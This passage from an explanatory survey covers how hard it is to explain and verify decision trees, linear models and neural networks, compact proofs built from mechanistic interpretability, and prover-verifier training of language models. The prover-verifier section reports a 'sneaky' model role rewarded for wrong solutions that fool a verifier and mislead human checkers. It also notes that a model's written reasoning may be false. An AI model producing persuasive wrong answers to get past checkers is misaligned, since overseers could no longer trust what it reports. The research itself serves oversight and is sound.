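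- Do a heavy load and high speed guarantee that it brakes? Yes, whatever the other two inputs are.
- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? Those two.
- If she knows only that the load is heavy, in how many of the eight possible situations does it brake? In six.

Barceló and colleagues studied how the difficulty of answering such questions grows with model size for three kinds of model. "Fast" means that the time needed to answer a question grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

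| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Whether certain inputs guarantee the decision | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees it | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of situations with a given answer | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

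A decision tree does well because a computer can go through it leaf by leaf. To find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision, the computer looks at each leaf with the opposite answer and counts how many tests on the way there would have to come out differently. To count the situations that lead to a given answer, it adds up how many each leaf with that answer covers. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, has no leaves to go through. Counting the input combinations that exceed the threshold is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

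For a network, checking whether one candidate set provides a guarantee is coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample is quick to check but there is no known fast way to show that none exists. Finding the smallest guarantee is therefore probably harder still.

The question about guarantees connects traceability with verifiability. Answering "Do a heavy load and high speed guarantee braking?" helps explain one decision, but it also means checking a rule that covers every input, which is formal verification. Whatever makes this kind of explanation easy to compute therefore makes verification easy too. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same ranking for questions about how much could have been different without changing the decision. Trees and linear models were again easier than networks.

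These results assume that P and NP differ. They also describe the worst case, so they don't rule out fast proofs for particular networks, such as those of ACAS Xu. The results compare models of equal size, but some tasks require a much larger tree than network. Suppose the robot should accept a 20-bit message only if it contains an even number of ones. A tree has to test every bit on every path, so it needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, while a network can check this with 20 ReLUs. A decision diagram whose branches can rejoin needs only 39 tests.

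Barceló and colleagues also proved that certain questions are harder for a computer to answer about deep networks than about shallow ones. They don't claim that this difficulty measures how hard a model is for people to understand. A computer can quickly answer some questions about a decision tree with a million leaves, but a person would struggle to understand the whole tree.

### What happens when the policies run

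*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compares control policies copied from trained networks into linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests use weighted sums), and small networks. The study produced about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games. The policies it compares were rewritten as plain Python without loops.

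Researchers measured how long a computer took to choose one action, which roughly corresponds to the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes, which corresponds to the effort of reading all of it. Decision trees were faster than neural networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree. But a tree could take up more bytes than a network with a similar number of parameters, so a controller that is easier to trace may take longer to read in full.

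The researchers then generated 500 random questions per task about whether a controller could ever choose certain actions in certain situations, such as whether a lunar lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. They timed the proofs that the controller could never choose those actions. Proof time rose roughly exponentially with a network's size and running time.

The study timed proofs only for networks, because trees need different verification software and the times would not be comparable. It criticizes Bastani and colleagues for making that comparison between VIPER's trees and networks using different programs. The study is good evidence that smaller networks are easier to verify, but it doesn't show how much easier trees are. The random questions it used may also be easier or harder than the safety rules an engineer would write.

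### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

If understanding a network helps to prove things about it, the proofs should get shorter as people understand the network better. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained 151 copies, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the copies were right 99.92% of the time.

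The first step was to work out how the network does the task. It has a single attention head, a component that sets how much each input number influences the output. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 7, 3, 10, 5, the 10 gets about 97% of the weight, so the network outputs 10. For 9, 9, 10, 9, the 10 still gets about 53%. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does a direct path from the last number to the output.

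Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that takes the network's weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A separate mathematical argument shows that the program can never overestimate. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. These are some of the results, with the operations rounded:

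| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Simplify the attention further | 2 million | 31.6% |

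Running the network on every input requires no understanding of how it works, but there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. The next strategy relies on the fact that the attention head in this kind of network averages the numbers, so a mixture of two distracting numbers can't be worse than the worse of the two alone. For example, if the network is right about 3, 3, 10, 5 and 7, 7, 10, 5, and about the related inputs with extra 10s or 5s, it must also be right about 3, 7, 10, 5. The proof therefore has to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other. It is about 4 million times shorter, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

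Grouping the small numbers uses more of the explanation. If a number is far below the largest, the head gives it little weight, so the program can use the most harmful small number instead of trying each one. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but loses 25 percentage points. The saving would grow with the range of numbers. If the network had to handle 64,000 numbers instead of 64, the work would grow about a billionfold for the longer of these two proofs and about a millionfold for the shorter one.

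Gross and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy with better ways of combining worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on a number *y*. When *y* is 0, the first part outputs 5 and the second outputs between −6 and −4. When *y* is 1, the first part outputs −5 and the second outputs between 4 and 6. Their sum is never below −1. But a program that takes the worst output of each part separately gets −5 − 6 = −11, because it combines *y* = 1 in one part with *y* = 0 in the other. The program can avoid this by first moving the second part's average for each *y* into the first part. The first part then becomes 0 in both cases, and what remains of the second part is never below −1, so the program gets the correct bound of −1. Without this trick, the 70.2% in the table would have been 34.9%.

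### Why small errors add up

An explanation of a network leaves out many small effects, but a proof has to allow for all of them. For example, 10,000 effects might each shift the result by up to 0.001 in either direction. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically no more than about 0.1. A proof can't rely on this cancellation unless someone knows why it happens. Otherwise, it must allow for a shift of 10, which may be enough to overturn every correct answer.

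Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention head. The head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several tables of weights, and in the product this preference is about 620 times as strong as the next largest pattern. Replacing the product with the preference alone causes only a small error. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying the tables out, but that made the proof longer.

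They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers. One alternative is to replace the guarantee with an estimate of what typically happens, which might be useful to a developer but would no longer be a proof.

Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks that more closely matched the simplified description of the attention head. A compact proof therefore also tests whether an explanation is faithful, and unlike a swap test on a sample, it covers every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four ways of explaining networks and judged compact proofs promising because these proofs account for many of the qualities of a good explanation.

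Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle the disagreement between the two teams with contradictory explanations of the same small network. The network is given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and built an idealised network that follows their own explanation exactly. If the idealised network scores the right answer above all others by more than the differences between the two networks could overturn, the real network must also be right.

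The new proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any of them. But the new proofs were only three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Previous researchers had explained most of the network but treated its ReLU layer as a black box. The paper explains the layer as estimating an area under a curve, with each unit contributing one strip, and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

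All these guarantees concern average accuracy, whereas a safety rule usually has to hold every time. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the network that picks the largest number could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs. So far, understanding how toy networks work has made proofs about them much shorter, but it hasn't produced the kind of proof a braking system needs, which would cover every input.

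### Does readability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models from the start. She called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, different learning methods often perform about equally well. Readable models also help people notice faults in the data, and fixing those faults may improve accuracy more than using a complicated model would.

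Rudin gives the example of predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. A learned list of rules predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial black box that may use more than 130 pieces of information. The three-test cancer tree from Demirović's group is similar evidence.

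Rudin also gave a reason to expect such results. For many data sets, a large number of models perform almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Later work by Rudin's group connected this with noise in the data. If 30% of cases are effectively coin tosses, no model can be right more than 85% of the time on average, and a simple one may get close. Recognising an object in a clear photograph involves far less chance, so making a model more complex can keep improving its accuracy.

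Even when a good simple model exists, finding it may take a lot of computing and expert knowledge, as Rudin acknowledges. People can also disagree about what counts as simple. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved in 2022 that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain kind of maze perfectly, and concluded that readability doesn't reduce performance there. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* questions whether such trees are readable at all. An engineer may struggle to say what one of their weighted sums, such as 0.8 times the distance minus 1.3 times the speed, represents.

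In that study's experiments, the trade-off between score and simplicity depended on the task. A small network offered the best combination for the lunar lander, as did a tree for Pong, where the most complicated policies did worse than simpler ones. None of the copies could master Seaquest, a submarine game described by 180 numbers. On average, copies did worse than the original networks on the simulated robots and the Atari games. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good controller could be, which supports Rudin for systems with a handful of sensors but not for those with hundreds.

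A readable system can perform worse than an unreadable one for reasons other than readability. On a racing track called Aalborg, the readable programs that Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined took 158 seconds per lap, 45% longer than the original networks' 109 seconds. But networks trained to drive more cautiously took 144 seconds. Much of the lost time therefore came from the cautious driving that let both kinds of controller finish unfamiliar tracks.

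Sometimes developers make a system interpretable by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy, as with OpenAI's sparse language models and the digit-reading system of Thoma and colleagues, who call the extra computation the "price of interpretability".

Proving that a system is safe limits its performance, because the guarantee must hold in the worst permitted conditions. For example, a delivery robot whose braking guard assumes wet ground has to drive more slowly even when the ground is dry.

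### Training models to give checkable answers

Language models are too large for any of these methods to make them readable, but developers can train them to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges whether they are right. Training repeats three steps:

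1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover gets a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In its "sneaky" role, it gets a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier, which provide harder examples for the next round.

Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though training used only a small model as the judge. But they got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same method can produce persuasive mistakes.

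When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to check. People made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model. Training the model to produce checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax".

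A follow-up from 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trains one model only to find correct answers and another to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a weaker model can check them, without changing the answers. This should avoid most of the loss, because the first model never has to trade accuracy for clarity.

The rewritten solution would be a poor trace, since it doesn't have to show how the first model reached its answer. This matters little in mathematics, where a reader can check each step without knowing where it came from, but much more for a decision such as ordering 400 vials of a drug. An investigator who read a clear argument for the order, written afterwards by another model, wouldn't learn from it that the agent had confused a monthly figure with a weekly one.

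### How different systems compare

The table gives typical cases. It assumes that the inputs have meaningful names and that the system keeps a log.

| System | Legibility | Traceability | Verifiability | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with up to about 15 tests | High | High | High | Often matches complex models on tables of data; poor on raw images |
| Tree with thousands of tests | Low | High | High for single decisions; hard when actions affect later inputs | Can come close to a network in control tasks |
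| Look-up table with millions of rows | Very low | One step, with no reason given | High | Good with few inputs; the table grows too fast with many |
| Linear model with a few named inputs | High | High | High for most questions | Good when effects simply add up |
| Short program with an unrestricted loop | Often high | High | May be impossible to prove that it stops | Varies with the task |
| Small network with a few inputs | Very low | Low | Often high for single outputs | Good in many control tasks |
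| Camera network feeding explicit rules | Rules only | High, down to the facts the network reported | Rules only | Limited by the network's errors and by the rules |
| Large network behind a runtime guard | Guard only | High for the guard's interventions | Guard only, under stated assumptions | Close to the network's, minus unnecessary interventions |
| Large language model | Very low | Low; written reasoning may be incomplete or false | Very low for the model; high for some of the code and proofs it writes | Best on language and open-ended tasks |
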